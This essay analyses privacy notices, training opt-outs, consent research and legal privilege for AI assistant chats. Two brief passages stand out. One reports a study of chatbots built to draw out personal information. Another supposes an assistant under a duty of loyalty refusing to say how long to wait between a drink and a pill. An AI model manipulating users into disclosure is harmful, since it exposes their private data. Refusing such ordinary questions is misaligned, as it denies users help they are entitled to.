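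None of these studies comes close to that design. The nearest is *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026), a small observational study. Ten computer science students did ordinary tasks, such as summarising documents and drafting emails, in a replica of ChatGPT, without being told that the study was about privacy. Like ChatGPT, the replica had a working training opt-out in its settings, but nobody looked for it in the first session.

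In the other session, a panel with a shortcut to the opt-out appeared whenever a student tried to send certain personal details. Of the eight students who noticed or explored the privacy settings in the panel, four opted out of training. Among the four who left it on, one had already removed the most important information from the messages. Another said "I would opt out of this", but decided to keep sharing after reading the description, which matched ChatGPT's own.

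Half of eight is a much higher rate than 7%, which suggests that many people who never touch the setting would use it if it were in front of them. But we can't estimate how many from eight computer science students, and the personal details in their tasks were invented. The panel also warned the students about sensitive information, so they may have been more cautious than someone who only saw a question about training. The Australian screening project had thousands of participants, so it is better evidence that the position of a question affects how many people answer it.

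The evidence is strong enough to show that a low opt-out rate is a poor measure of whether users accept training, because seven in ten don't know that they can refuse. It is much weaker on what they would choose if they knew. Many would probably leave training on, some of them gladly, and a company could find out how many by asking everyone directly.

### Do users mistake a product for a therapist?

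Participants in clinical trials can understand much of a consent form and still think the study is designed around their own treatment. Writers on mental health chatbots have suggested that users make a similar mistake. The comparison seems to begin with *Your robot therapist is not your therapist* (Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon, 2023).

They argue from an invented patient, Jane, who loses her job and can no longer easily afford weekly therapy. Her therapist suggests a chatbot that costs $10 a month, explaining that it will track Jane's mood, support her treatment and send an alert if she gets much worse. Jane feels better for a while and tells the chatbot things she had never told the therapist. Later, under stress in a new job, she tells it she is having suicidal thoughts. It offers exercises, reading and helpline numbers, and alerts the therapist, who calls. Jane is disappointed that the chatbot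 couldn't give her the care she needed.

Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon call this a therapeutic misconception, because Jane overestimated what the chatbot could do as a therapist. They think marketing encourages the mistake. Woebot's website, for example, said the chatbot should "not replace clinical care" but also promoted it as a way to get around waiting lists and long distances. They also blame biased design, the bond that users form with a chatbot, and how little it lets patients take part in decisions.

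Jane mostly misjudged how well the chatbot works. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* sets out Horng and Grady's terms, under which this looks more like a therapeutic misestimation, a mistake about the likely benefit. The psychiatric patients in Appelbaum's original interviews misunderstood how researchers had chosen their treatment, which a patient can do even if the treatment works perfectly. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon touch on this second kind of mistake when they note that a therapist might adopt a chatbot to take on more patients and earn more, but they don't develop the point.

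It matters less for privacy if users misjudge the quality of the advice than if they misunderstand whose interests the service serves or who can see the conversation.

The mistake about interests is closer to the original misconception. An assistant's answers may well be meant to help the user. The mistake would be to assume that the company also decides what to keep, what to train on and which ads to show for the user's benefit. Some interviewees in the 2025 study by Kwesi and colleagues talked as if a chatbot had no commercial interests behind it. One complained that therapists "hold stuff like that hostage" to get patients to pay for another appointment, and so trusted ChatGPT more. Another felt that therapists brought their own problems into sessions, while the chatbot focused on the user's concerns.

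Neither remark proves the person was mistaken. A chatbot doesn't charge for a second appointment, and its answer may be more attentive than a tired therapist's. To find out whether these users misunderstood the company's interests, the researchers would have had to ask them about the company as well as the conversation.

There is better evidence that users are wrong about who can see their chats. Seven of the 21 interviewees thought that laws such as HIPAA, the US health privacy law, protected what they told a chatbot. One remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms, which actually permit the company to use the chats, contained something similar: "I assume that's on what I click to agree and submit."

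Seven out of 21 is a third, but with such a small sample, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 15% to 57%. Even that range assumes the interviewees were randomly selected, which they weren't. Not everyone makes the mistake. Another interviewee said of chatbots, "I don't think it has laws really protecting it", and Tran and colleagues' participants doubted on average that their chats would stay private. Many users seem to be generally suspicious without a clear idea of who might be reading. Of Malki and colleagues' participants, 91% thought it possible that a company's staff could read chats, but only 39.8% had considered it before the survey.

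Users may also be wrong about which other companies receive their data. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through the steps of booking a hotel with Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used an extension from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their information went. They were more trusting and less concerned when the booking involved a separate company, apparently because they pictured that arrangement more simply. People usually trust outside companies less, so the simpler picture may have led participants to overlook the additional recipient.

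The two mistakes can occur separately. The interviewee who valued the chatbot's attention also believed that researchers had access to the conversations and used them elsewhere. Another user might know that the company wants to make money but still think the law stops its staff from reading messages about the user's drinking.

So far, the parallel with therapeutic misconception is supported far more by argument than by measurement. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* reports the misconception as a theme in students' answers. Some students thought AI could offer therapy like a human professional's because it could "generate more suitable advice". This is again a belief about what AI is able to do, and the theme doesn't show how common the belief is. *TherapyProbe* (2026) says only that the misconception "can occur" when users form bonds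 with systems that can't provide real therapy. It cites a study in which 18 of 24 users of the chatbots Woebot and Wysa reported such bonds, but people can be attached to a chatbot without believing anything false about it.

No published scale seems to measure the misconception in chatbot users. A useful one would measure each belief separately. It could ask users whether a company employee might read the conversation, whether the company decides how long to keep it based on what is best for the user, and how the advice is likely to compare with a therapist's. The research on consent also suggests asking soon after the conversation and letting people answer in their own words.

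The answers would affect what a notice should say. A plain sentence next to the message box might correct a specific false belief, such as that HIPAA covers the chat. The belief that the company handles the chat for the user's benefit may be harder to correct, because participants in clinical trials often keep the corresponding belief even after a careful explanation.

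## Can a notice or privacy setting make people reveal more?

In a few experiments, privacy settings made students reveal more, sometimes in ways that left them more exposed. Notices have less consistent effects. Some make people more careful, while others go unread or are soon forgotten. Most of this evidence predates AI assistants, and nobody seems to have randomly varied the privacy notice in a real assistant and measured what users typed next.

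### The control paradox

People who wear seat belts tend to drive more recklessly, which cancels out some of the protection. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) suspected that privacy settings similarly lead people to reveal more. They distinguish between control over whether information is released, who can see it, and what those people do with it. Most of the harm depends on what people do with the information, but settings usually cover only release and access. Someone deciding whether to release a fact may not think about what happens to it afterwards.

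They tested this on students in three experiments. In the first, 132 students answered questions for what they thought was a new campus networking site, and could skip any question. The researchers told one group that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group faced less risk but answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% for the first group, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

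Brandimarte and colleagues think the students in the second group held back because they had less control over publication. These students could instead have made less effort because their profiles might never appear, but they wrote as much as the first group in answer to open questions about their courses. A dislike of uncertainty is harder to rule out, because both groups could skip any question and differed only in whether they knew what would happen to their answers.

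The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if both faculty and students could see the site than if only students could. When publication was certain, including faculty made less difference. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that feeling in control distracted students from who would read their answers. The evidence for this is weak, since the key result only just reached statistical significance.

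Only the third experiment gave people more control. Researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing and taking drugs. In one group, answering a question automatically gave the researchers permission to publish the answer anonymously. Other students gave permission separately by ticking a box that started out empty, so they could answer without allowing publication.

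The students with a box revealed more and let the researchers publish more. The share of questions that students both answered and released was about 25 percentage points higher with one box covering all the answers than with no box, and 36 points higher with a box beside each question. Another group also had boxes for gender, age and country of birth, details that make a person much easier to identify. Everyone in that group ticked all of those boxes, and they were about as willing to answer the sensitive questions as students who had only the single box.

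The group without a box was in much the same position as the user in version A, who can refuse only by not sending the message. The empty box resembles the opt-in in version C. So a user with a real choice about training might both say more about their drinking and agree to training.

That wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. People may be happier to help when someone asks them, and Brandimarte and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for how much their participants should have revealed. Lower concern about privacy also explained only an eighth to a quarter of the effect, so most of it may have had little to do with feeling safer.

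*Is Privacy Controllable?* (2019) cites two studies with similar findings. In one, people felt more comfortable sharing their location when they got feedback about it. In the other, a little more control over data collection made people more tolerant of tailored ads.

### Notices that people forget or avoid

Adjerid and colleagues (2013) tested notices instead of settings. They found that people judged a notice partly by comparison with an earlier one. Under the same terms, people revealed more if the earlier notice had been less protective, and revealed less if it had been more protective. In another experiment, people were more cautious when a notice said that a riskier audience could see their answers, but a short distraction between the notice and the questions weakened the effect. Users of an AI assistant may go months between seeing the notice at sign-up and typing something sensitive.

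People also avoid notices deliberately. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews evidence that people sometimes turn down useful, free information. In one example, 27% of intravenous drug users who took an HIV test didn't return for the result.

In *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, Svirsky (2022) tested whether people do the same with privacy. An earlier draft, *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?* (2018), describes the design. People recruited online could take a survey about their health and finances anonymously or log in with Facebook, which gave the researcher their public profile and email address.

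One group chose directly between anonymity and an extra 50 cents, and 67% chose anonymity. Another group could see the two payments, but not which one required giving up their privacy. They could find out instantly and for free by clicking a button, but 56% didn't, and only 40% of the group kept their profile private. A later version, with 117 people in the first group and 130 in the second, found almost the same gap, 64% to 40%.

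To test whether people just couldn't be bothered to click, Svirsky hid a second sum of money instead of the privacy setting. 66% of people clicked to see the money, compared with 42% who clicked to see the privacy setting. Many people therefore seem to have preferred not to know what they were giving up.

Svirsky concludes that there is reason to doubt privacy laws that rely on notices, because people avoided a notice only two words long ("high privacy" or "low privacy"). But people who chose directly saw the same two words, and most acted on what they read. The experiment is therefore better evidence against notices that people have to open than against notices they can't miss. ChatGPT's training switch takes more clicks to reach than Svirsky's button.

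Svirsky happened to run the experiment shortly before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy was found to have obtained data on millions of Facebook users. At the height of the scandal, 58% of those with the hidden setting kept their profile private, up from 40%. Forty days later the figure was 46%. Among people who chose directly, the share choosing privacy hardly changed, from 67% to 64%. The news seems to have made people more likely to look at the hidden setting, without making them value privacy more.

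### How reliable are these experiments?

No direct replication of the control paradox with human participants seems to have been published. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes the paradox among 11 experiments used to test whether language models can imitate people's behaviour. Even if a model reproduces the pattern, its training data may have included descriptions of the original experiment, so the result can't replace a replication with people.

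FORRT's *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* records a failed replication in 2024 of a related study, about people who withhold personal information. The failure is a reason for caution about small, striking results in this field, though it doesn't show whether the control paradox is real. Replications in the social sciences have on average found effects about half as large as the originals. If that applied to the networking site, the gap would shrink from 19 percentage points to about 10.

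Svirsky's result is somewhat better supported because the gap appeared in several rounds with new participants, although the same researcher ran them all. None of these experiments involved a conversation, and the participants needed nothing from the people asking the questions. A user who wants to know whether their medication is safe with alcohol has a much stronger reason to answer honestly.

### What happens in a chat

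The conversation itself can affect how much people reveal. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one designed to draw out personal information. People revealed significantly more to the chatbots designed to draw it out, and with some conversational styles they hardly felt more at risk. Ordinary assistants are not designed to do this, but a notice read at sign-up may still have little influence during a friendly conversation.

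In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested privacy controls that people use after a conversation. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews. One group submitted the transcript as it was. Another could edit it freely. The third could also edit it freely, and a language model marked identifying details, such as names, employers and dates, and suggested a label or vaguer wording to replace each one. The researchers told both editing groups in advance that they would be able to edit.

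| | No editing | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Identifying details per message at the end | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
| Change in identifying details from editing | None | Up 2.6% | Down 41.2% |
| People who removed details | None | 22.6% | 71.2% |
| "Improved my sense of privacy control" (out of 5) | Not asked | 3.92 | 4.08 |

AI-aided editing worked well, and the answers remained about as relevant, clear and specific as in the other groups. Free editing had almost no effect on privacy. People mostly used it to correct typos or add something they had forgotten. The percentages in the paper imply only about 26 free edits, and three of them added identifying details, which is too few to show that free editing generally makes people reveal more. The paper also reports that 14 people in the free-editing group (22.6%) removed details, which is hard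 to reconcile with the roughly five edits that did so.

The two editing groups felt about equally in control, although only one had become much harder to identify. Li and colleagues think free editing may give people a false sense of safety. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if people had revealed more because they expected to edit later.

Working back from the final figures gives an estimate of about 0.25 identifying details per message during the interview for the free-editing group, almost exactly the same as for the group that couldn't edit. So there is no sign of the control paradox here. The AI-aided group seems to have started lower, at about 0.18, so part of its advantage may have existed before anyone edited. These estimates are based on averages, and a proper test would compare the original transcripts.

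The people who revealed the most also remained relatively exposed after using the tool. The quarter of the AI-aided group with the fewest identifying details started with an average of 3.5 and removed 62% of them, which would leave about one per person. The quarter with the most started with 13.3 and removed 36%, which would leave eight or nine.

For the user who has been drinking, a tool like this could remove their name and employer while keeping the mentions of drinking and medication, which the assistant needs. But it would have to do so before they sent the message. In an ordinary chat, the company receives each message immediately, so editing the transcript afterwards would be too late.

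Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested a privacy panel on ten computer science students. It appeared before students sent a message and ran inside the browser, so it could find names and addresses without first sending them to a company. Students could replace a detail with a label, a vaguer version or a fake. They concentrated mostly on their tasks without the panel and thought more about privacy when it appeared. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to an experiment that varies a privacy notice inside a chat, but it isn't very close. Every student used the version without the panel first, so some of the change could have come from practice.

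Warnings during a chat can also become a nuisance. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested live warnings about various AI risks in ChatGPT and Claude for about a week. It recommends concentrating on serious concerns, limiting repetition and letting users control how often warnings appear. It also notes that sending a chat to a separate model for checking may expose it to another company. The AI-aided editing in *Disclose with Care* had this drawback because it relied on OpenAI's models to find the identifying details.

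### Do notices do nothing, reassure people or help them?

Critics sometimes argue that notices have no effect, and sometimes that notices make people feel safer than they are. A notice can't do both to the same person at once, and the evidence for the two claims is different.

Notices can change what people do, as better consent forms can improve what people understand, but only if people see them when they are deciding. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2022), in *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, describe an experiment in which people used their own credit cards to buy batteries or a sex toy online. When the search results showed only prices, most people bought from the cheapest shop. When the results also showed clearly how well each shop protected privacy, most people paid about 5% more for better protection. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data*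 reports that people became less willing to share psychological data when the recipient could profit by trading it.

Some evidence suggests that privacy settings and notices give people false reassurance, though more of it concerns settings. In the third control experiment, the students who got a tick box revealed more, and the free editors felt in control without becoming harder to identify. The best evidence on notices is a survey finding, cited in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026), that more than half of Americans believe a company with a privacy policy can't trade their data. The policy reassures them even though they presumably haven't read it.

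Notices can also make people reveal less. Acquisti and colleagues report that credible assurances of confidentiality often made people less willing to answer sensitive questions, apparently by reminding them that there was something to worry about. Someone who withholds details when asking about medication could get worse advice.

The most promising results come from controls that address a specific risk while people can still avoid it. For example, a tool can mark an employer's name and offer a vaguer phrase. This shows people the problem and lets them fix it with a click, whereas a blank editing box leaves them to find it themselves. Only small or short studies support this so far, and *Disclose with Care* covered a topic much less sensitive than addiction. Removing names also doesn't limit how a company itself uses chats from an account it can identify.

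### The case for more transparency

People say they value privacy and then give their data away for little in return, a pattern known as the "privacy paradox". Cofone thinks they are responding sensibly to uncertainty, because they can't know who will get their data or what the consequences will be. Many researchers instead think people are tempted by the immediate reward and neglect the later harm.

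These explanations predict different choices by people who understand their own situation. Someone who fears temptation should want to commit in advance, as a dieter does by keeping no biscuits at home, while someone who lacks information should want to keep their options open until they know more.

Cofone tested this with 357 Americans, who chose between two Starbucks vouchers. One was worth $7, but a website would publish the person's name and favourite drink. The other was worth $5 and kept that information private. People could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. Waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1 for some people, while choosing immediately did so for others. Everyone received their voucher at the same time.

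| | Chose privacy immediately | Chose publication immediately | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither choice cost extra | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Choosing immediately cost $1 | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

When waiting cost a dollar, 14.4% still waited, while 10% paid a dollar to choose immediately and lock in their privacy. Cofone takes this as a sign that people value flexibility more than commitment, but the comparison is between 17 people and 12, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

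Cofone puts more weight on how people responded to the charges. A charge for choosing immediately raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while a charge for waiting lowered it by only 7. However, only 22% waited when it was free, so the share had much more room to rise than to fall. Some people may also have waited to get the extra dollar. Most people chose immediately when waiting cost nothing, which counts slightly against the idea that they wanted more information. Cofone also deliberately used a favourite coffee, which is far less sensitive than a drinking problem, to measure how people value privacy when nothing bad is likely to happen.

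The argument doesn't depend entirely on this experiment. Surveys have found that most users of AI assistants don't know they can opt out of training, and people can hardly be inconsistent about a choice they have never heard of. But Svirsky's result is a problem for Cofone. Many people chose not to click, even though clicking would have removed their uncertainty instantly and for free, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

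Cofone and Svirsky may disagree less about what companies should do than about why they should do it. Cofone wants notices that explain what a company could infer from people's data, where the data may go next and what the consequences might be, and that display the most important points prominently. Svirsky's results also support displaying important points prominently, because people who saw the privacy setting in the experiment mostly acted on it.

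The other half of Cofone's proposal is a right to revisit past choices. The main example is Europe's right to be forgotten, which lets people have some personal data erased or removed from search results. Cofone would extend it to what language models say about a named person. Revisiting past choices makes sense if people learn about risks only after they have shared something. The Havasupai donors could have used such a right if anyone had told them about the later studies.

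The control paradox suggests that people may reveal more if they expect to be able to take it back. Kumar, Miller and Milne (2026), in *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape*, found in six experiments that offering people ways to provide, keep or delete their data can change how vulnerable they feel and how much they share afterwards. Participants who could edit freely in *Disclose with Care* didn't reveal more during the interview, so this risk may be small.

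It is more serious if the right doesn't do what people expect. More than half the participants in the UK survey of AI users thought that deleting their chats would also remove what a model had learned from them. A user might mention their drinking because they can delete the chat later, but the company probably can't remove what a model has already learned from it. A warning next to the delete button would come too late for this user. It would be more useful where people decide whether to allow training.

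## How does medical research differ from talking to an AI assistant?

Some participants misunderstand a trial even after a nurse has explained it to them in person. A company that explains its data practices in a document hardly anyone opens would presumably do worse. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Many participants in medical research misunderstand important facts, even though someone is there to explain the study, a review board has approved it and they have one main decision to make.
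2. Users of AI assistants get a notice without any of these aids.
3. People without the aids will understand no more than people who have them.
4. So we should expect notices from AI assistants to do no better than consent in medical research.

The evidence for premise 1 is strong, although most participants do understand most of the main facts. But a review board's main job is to stop bad studies, rather than to help participants understand them as a nurse does. Someone who misunderstands an approved trial is therefore in less danger than they would be if no board had reviewed it. Premise 2 is slightly too strong, because users can ask the assistant about its own notice, though its answers may be wrong.

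Premise 3 is the weakest because it depends on both groups having equally difficult things to learn. Random assignment is a strange idea to a patient who expects a doctor to choose their treatment. "Staff may read this chat" is much easier to grasp. In Svirsky's experiment, most people who saw a two-word privacy label acted on it. A good notice might therefore do better than a consent form, provided people see it.

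The two UK surveys are enough to show that existing notices fail, without the medical analogy. They found that only 29% and 14% of users knew they could opt out of training, whereas about 76% of trial participants know they can withdraw. The people and the questions differ, but the gap is very large. The analogy can't show that a better notice would also fail, or that users need as much protection as patients, because both depend on how the two settings differ. In the table, a difference favours notices if it makes a notice more likely to be enough.

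| | Medical research | AI assistant | Favours notices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Injury or side effects | Exposure or misuse of information | Yes, for most messages |
| The person's situation | Often ill, sometimes desperate | Usually neither | Yes, for most messages |
| What they agree to | A written protocol | An open-ended chat and later uses | No |
| Decisions | One main decision | Thousands of small ones | Partly |
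| Explanation | Staff who can notice confusion | Software that answers at any hour | Partly |
| Outside review | Usually required | Usually not required | No |
| Confidentiality | A professional duty | Mostly the company's own terms | No |
| Other people | Sometimes affected | Often mentioned | No |
| Going elsewhere | May mean losing treatment | Takes a minute | Yes, if services differ |

### Risk and need

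The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two doctors who check a man for cancer without asking him. One examines his testicles, which is a serious wrong, while the other studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk and may have done nothing wrong. Both doctors interfere equally with the man's plans, so the difference seems to be that the first touches and scrutinises a sensitive part of his body. If so, part of the reason for strict consent in medicine doesn't apply when a company stores a chat.

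However, the entry also applies the consent requirement to a person's "private sphere", and a message about drinking plausibly belongs there. Harm from information can also be harder to deal with than a side effect. A participant who gets a rash knows about it and can leave the trial, but a user may never learn that someone has read their chat, and the harm may come years later from a company they have never heard of. Such information had buyers years before ChatGPT. *Ethical Responsibilities for Companies That Process Personal Data* (McCoy, Allen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a data broker that sold lists of people it classified as "alcoholism sufferers".

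Most messages to an AI assistant carry little risk, so a notice is enough for them. A trial-style consent process before a request for a soup recipe would waste people's time and teach them to click through the next one.

Most users are also healthy and in no hurry, unlike many patients who consider a trial. But the most sensitive messages tend to come from the people who most need help. The Daily Journal's *California’s companion chatbot law may be creating discoverable records* cites RAND research indicating that about one in eight US adolescents and young adults use chatbots for mental health support. The difference from medicine mostly disappears for someone who has just taken a pill after several drinks and wants an answer now. That user has less time to think than a patient, who can often take a consent form home.

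### Protocols and conversations

A trial follows a written protocol, so before joining, participants can find out how many visits there will be, which drugs they might get and when the study ends. Someone talking to an AI assistant has no such plan to consult. They may start by asking why they sleep badly and mention their drinking twenty minutes later, so when they saw the privacy notice, they couldn't have known what they would reveal. The company may not know how it will use the chat either. OpenAI, for example, began testing ads after people had been confiding in ChatGPT for more than three years.

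Nobody can list all the later uses of a chat log. This is a problem for privacy notices, but equally for consent forms for stored blood, as the Havasupai found. In this respect, a chat log is more like a biobank than a drug trial. Medicine's remedies for biobanks, such as asking donors for consent again or limiting what later studies may do, would help users more than a longer notice.

McCoy and colleagues propose a limit of this kind. Companies should collect and use only what they need for a service the person has requested, or what that person would reasonably anticipate. Listing a purpose in the privacy policy wouldn't be enough, because a company can list as many purposes as it likes. Their example is an app that maps people's runs. Users expect it to record their location during a run, but some of these apps have kept tracking them afterwards.

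A trial participant can spend an evening thinking about their one main decision, but users of an AI assistant make a small decision with every message, and nobody can deliberate about each one. People also can't keep up with privacy notices. McCoy and colleagues cite an estimate, now more than ten years old, that reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take about 250 hours a year, or more than six working weeks.

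Unlike trial participants, though, users can practise by asking an assistant harmless questions before they trust it with anything serious. They quickly learn about what they can see, such as bad answers and ads. But years of use may teach them nothing about staff opening their chats or a company using those chats for training, because they can't see either happen. Everyone in the main part of Grosse and Ebert's survey used an assistant at least weekly, but few knew about the opt-out.

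The best reason to think a notice can do more for users than for patients is that users choose what to type. A patient in a drug trial can't take the drug without risking its side effects, but a user can ask whether alcohol is safe with a certain medication, and get most of the answer, without saying that they have been drinking. A short notice beside the message box could prompt them to leave such details out. Leaving them out works less well when the answer depends on how much they drank, what else they take and whether they have liver trouble. The company may also guess why they are asking.

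### Who explains, and who checks

Nebeker argues in *Can We Do Better Than a Consent Form?* that consent to health research should be a conversation. Unlike a privacy notice, a nurse can see a patient frown and ask what is wrong, and trials of ways to improve consent suggest that such conversations often help.

An assistant can respond to what people type at any hour and without running out of time, and some people may find it easier to ask software an embarrassing question. It is also available when a user is about to reveal something, whereas the research nurse is usually unavailable by the time a participant has second thoughts. But the company that runs the assistant has an interest in keeping the user talking. Medical researchers have a similar conflict of interest because they need recruits, which is one reason review boards check what researchers plan to tell people.

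Review boards also reject studies whose risks they think outweigh the knowledge to be gained, which protects even participants who have understood nothing. McCoy and colleagues note that academic researchers answer to their institutions and often to federal rules, while companies that use personal data face much less oversight. If users of an AI assistant don't understand its privacy notice, only general law and the company's own restraint protect them.

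### Confidentiality and privilege

An evidentiary privilege goes further than a duty of confidentiality because it stops a court from forcing a professional to reveal what a client has told them. *Position* (2025) points out that people ask language models for help with matters that therapists, doctors and lawyers would have to keep confidential, but don't get the same legal protection.

Selvarajah explains in *Who Knows?* that American health privacy law often depends on who holds the information. For instance, records of treatment for substance use disorders have extra federal protection that limits their release without the patient's consent or a suitable court order. That protection might cover what the user who has been drinking tells an alcohol clinic, but it doesn't cover the same story typed into an ordinary assistant.

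A notice also can't stop a court from ordering disclosure. In The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Most belonged to people with no connection to the case, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*. OpenAI would have had to comply even if it had warned them all. In a divorce, a spouse's lawyer could seek chats about drinking from the user as well as from the company.

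A notice may even weaken a user's legal position. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) describes how, in November 2025, FBI agents seized devices holding 31 documents that a defendant, Bradley Heppner, had generated with Claude. Heppner said he had planned to share the exchanges with his attorney, but Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that they were not privileged. O’Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) reports that he ruled this way partly because communications with Claude weren't confidential. The National Law Review takes this part of the ruling to mean that nobody could reasonably have expected the chats to stay private.

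If a company's terms say that it may keep, read and reuse chats, an opponent in court can cite those terms as evidence that the user had no reason to expect privacy. Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, think courts should resist this reasoning. They argue that the question is whether clients took reasonable steps to keep something confidential, and the law doesn't expect clients to check their homes for wiretaps or study the "technical fine print" of an online service.

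### Other people and other services

The user may mention that their wife found the bottles or a colleague has been covering for them at work. Neither person has seen the notice, and the user can't consent for them. Trial participants may also describe their families, but the researchers have to protect what they learn. McCoy and colleagues add that companies can use what one person reveals to draw conclusions about others in the same social network or demographic group.

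Messaging apps have a similar problem. *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) lists group consent among the things companies must consider before adding AI features to encrypted messaging. Without it, one member could switch on an assistant that processes everyone's messages. Even a user who understood everything and fully controlled their own data couldn't protect the other people in the chat, who need rules that don't depend on that user's decision.

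Leaving is usually easier for users than for patients. A patient with a rare disease may find only one suitable trial, while a user who dislikes a notice can open another assistant in a minute or ring a pharmacist. This makes notices more useful because people can compare services before choosing one, but only if the services differ. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) found that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default and reserves a right to human review. Switching can still get someone a better opt-out, but probably not a provider whose staff can never read their messages.

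### Opt-in defaults and bans

People will keep mentioning their wives and colleagues whatever legislators do, but a company's duties, default settings and ability to read chats can change. The proposals below would protect the message about drinking in different ways.

| Proposal | Training on the message | Staff reading it | A court demanding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for training | Only if the user agrees | No change | No change |
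| Duty of loyalty | Not if it harms the user | Not if it harms the user | Little change |
| Legal privilege | No change | No change | Usually blocked |
| Outside review | Only with approval | Only with approval | No change |
| Processing the company can't read | Prevented | Prevented | Little or nothing for the company to hand over |

The People-First Chatbot Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would require companies to get adults' affirmative consent before training on what they type, and would ban training on children's chats. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model legislation for the bill, says the bill would also limit targeted advertising, let users delete their chats and stop companies from giving police access without a warrant. EPIC also reports that a New Jersey bill based on the same model legislation passed an Assembly committee in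 October. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills across the states this year, many of which will presumably fail.

The main objection to opt-in is that too few people would agree and that those who did would be unlike everyone else, so a model might learn little about helping people who drink. McCoy and colleagues reply that opt-in can work, since the genetics company 23andMe reported that 80% of its users had opted in to research. But those customers had already chosen to send the company their saliva, and medical research is an easier cause to support than a commercial model. In the Australian screening project, most of those who answered wouldn't share their data with commercial organisations. Neither result is a good guide to how many people would opt in to AI training.

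Opt-in also gives people another question to answer. To reduce the number of questions, McCoy and colleagues would have companies drop uses of data with little social value, such as behavioural advertising, and keep opt-in for valuable ones, such as medical research. They cite a survey in which most digital publishers saw no notable benefit from behavioural advertising. But an AI company that knows what its users worry about might profit much more from such advertising, and would say that the ads pay for free answers.

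In June 2026, US lawmakers also proposed banning the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). The ban would protect people who never read a notice or open a settings page, but it wouldn't stop a company from using the data for its own purposes.

### Duties of loyalty

A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that this duty doesn't extend to conversational AI, so an assistant could favour an advertiser over a user without the user's knowledge. If companies had a duty of loyalty, they couldn't use a chat about drinking against the user, even if a notice said they might. They might also have to reveal conflicts of interest. In the paper's example, a user asks Grok about Elon Musk, and Grok's answer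 includes a reminder that it is unlikely to be neutral because of who owns it.

The law could place fiduciary duties on AI companies, which are legal persons. That would address Robbins's objection, in *Against an AI Privilege*, that AI systems can't owe such duties because they aren't legal persons.

A more serious objection is that an assistant with a duty to act in people's best interests wouldn't do everything they asked. It might refuse to say how long to wait between a drink and a pill, and tell the user to stop drinking instead. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* accepts that the duty would need careful limits to avoid denying users' autonomy. Applying the duty only to data would avoid most of this problem, because a company can keep users' data confidential without judging how they should live.

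Even a narrower duty would conflict with the interests of shareholders, who may profit from uses the duty forbids. Courts would also have to decide which uses are disloyal. Training on the chat about drinking, for example, carries some risk for the user but may also give them better answers next year.

### A legal privilege for AI conversations

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege", comparing conversations with an AI to those with a lawyer or doctor. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have created a version of this privilege, covering chats that would have been privileged with a human professional. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people need to speak frankly to get the best medical treatment or legal advice, according to *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers,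 2026). A House committee approved the bill 6–0 and the House passed it, but a Senate committee held it in March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from June.

Robbins opposes a legal privilege for conversations with AI assistants because it would hide relevant evidence from courts. Existing privileges protect a trusting human relationship in which the listener has an enforceable duty of secrecy, whereas an AI company can change its terms. People could also pass incriminating material through an assistant to keep it out of court. Robbins sees no evidence that a privilege would make users more candid, since they already reveal sensitive things without one.

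Robbins is probably right about candour, but people who have already revealed something can still suffer when it comes out in court. Roth and Wexler describe another justification for privilege, based on dignity, which is that someone in legal trouble should be able to talk safely to at least one person who is on their side. Part of the dispute is whether an AI assistant is on anyone's side.

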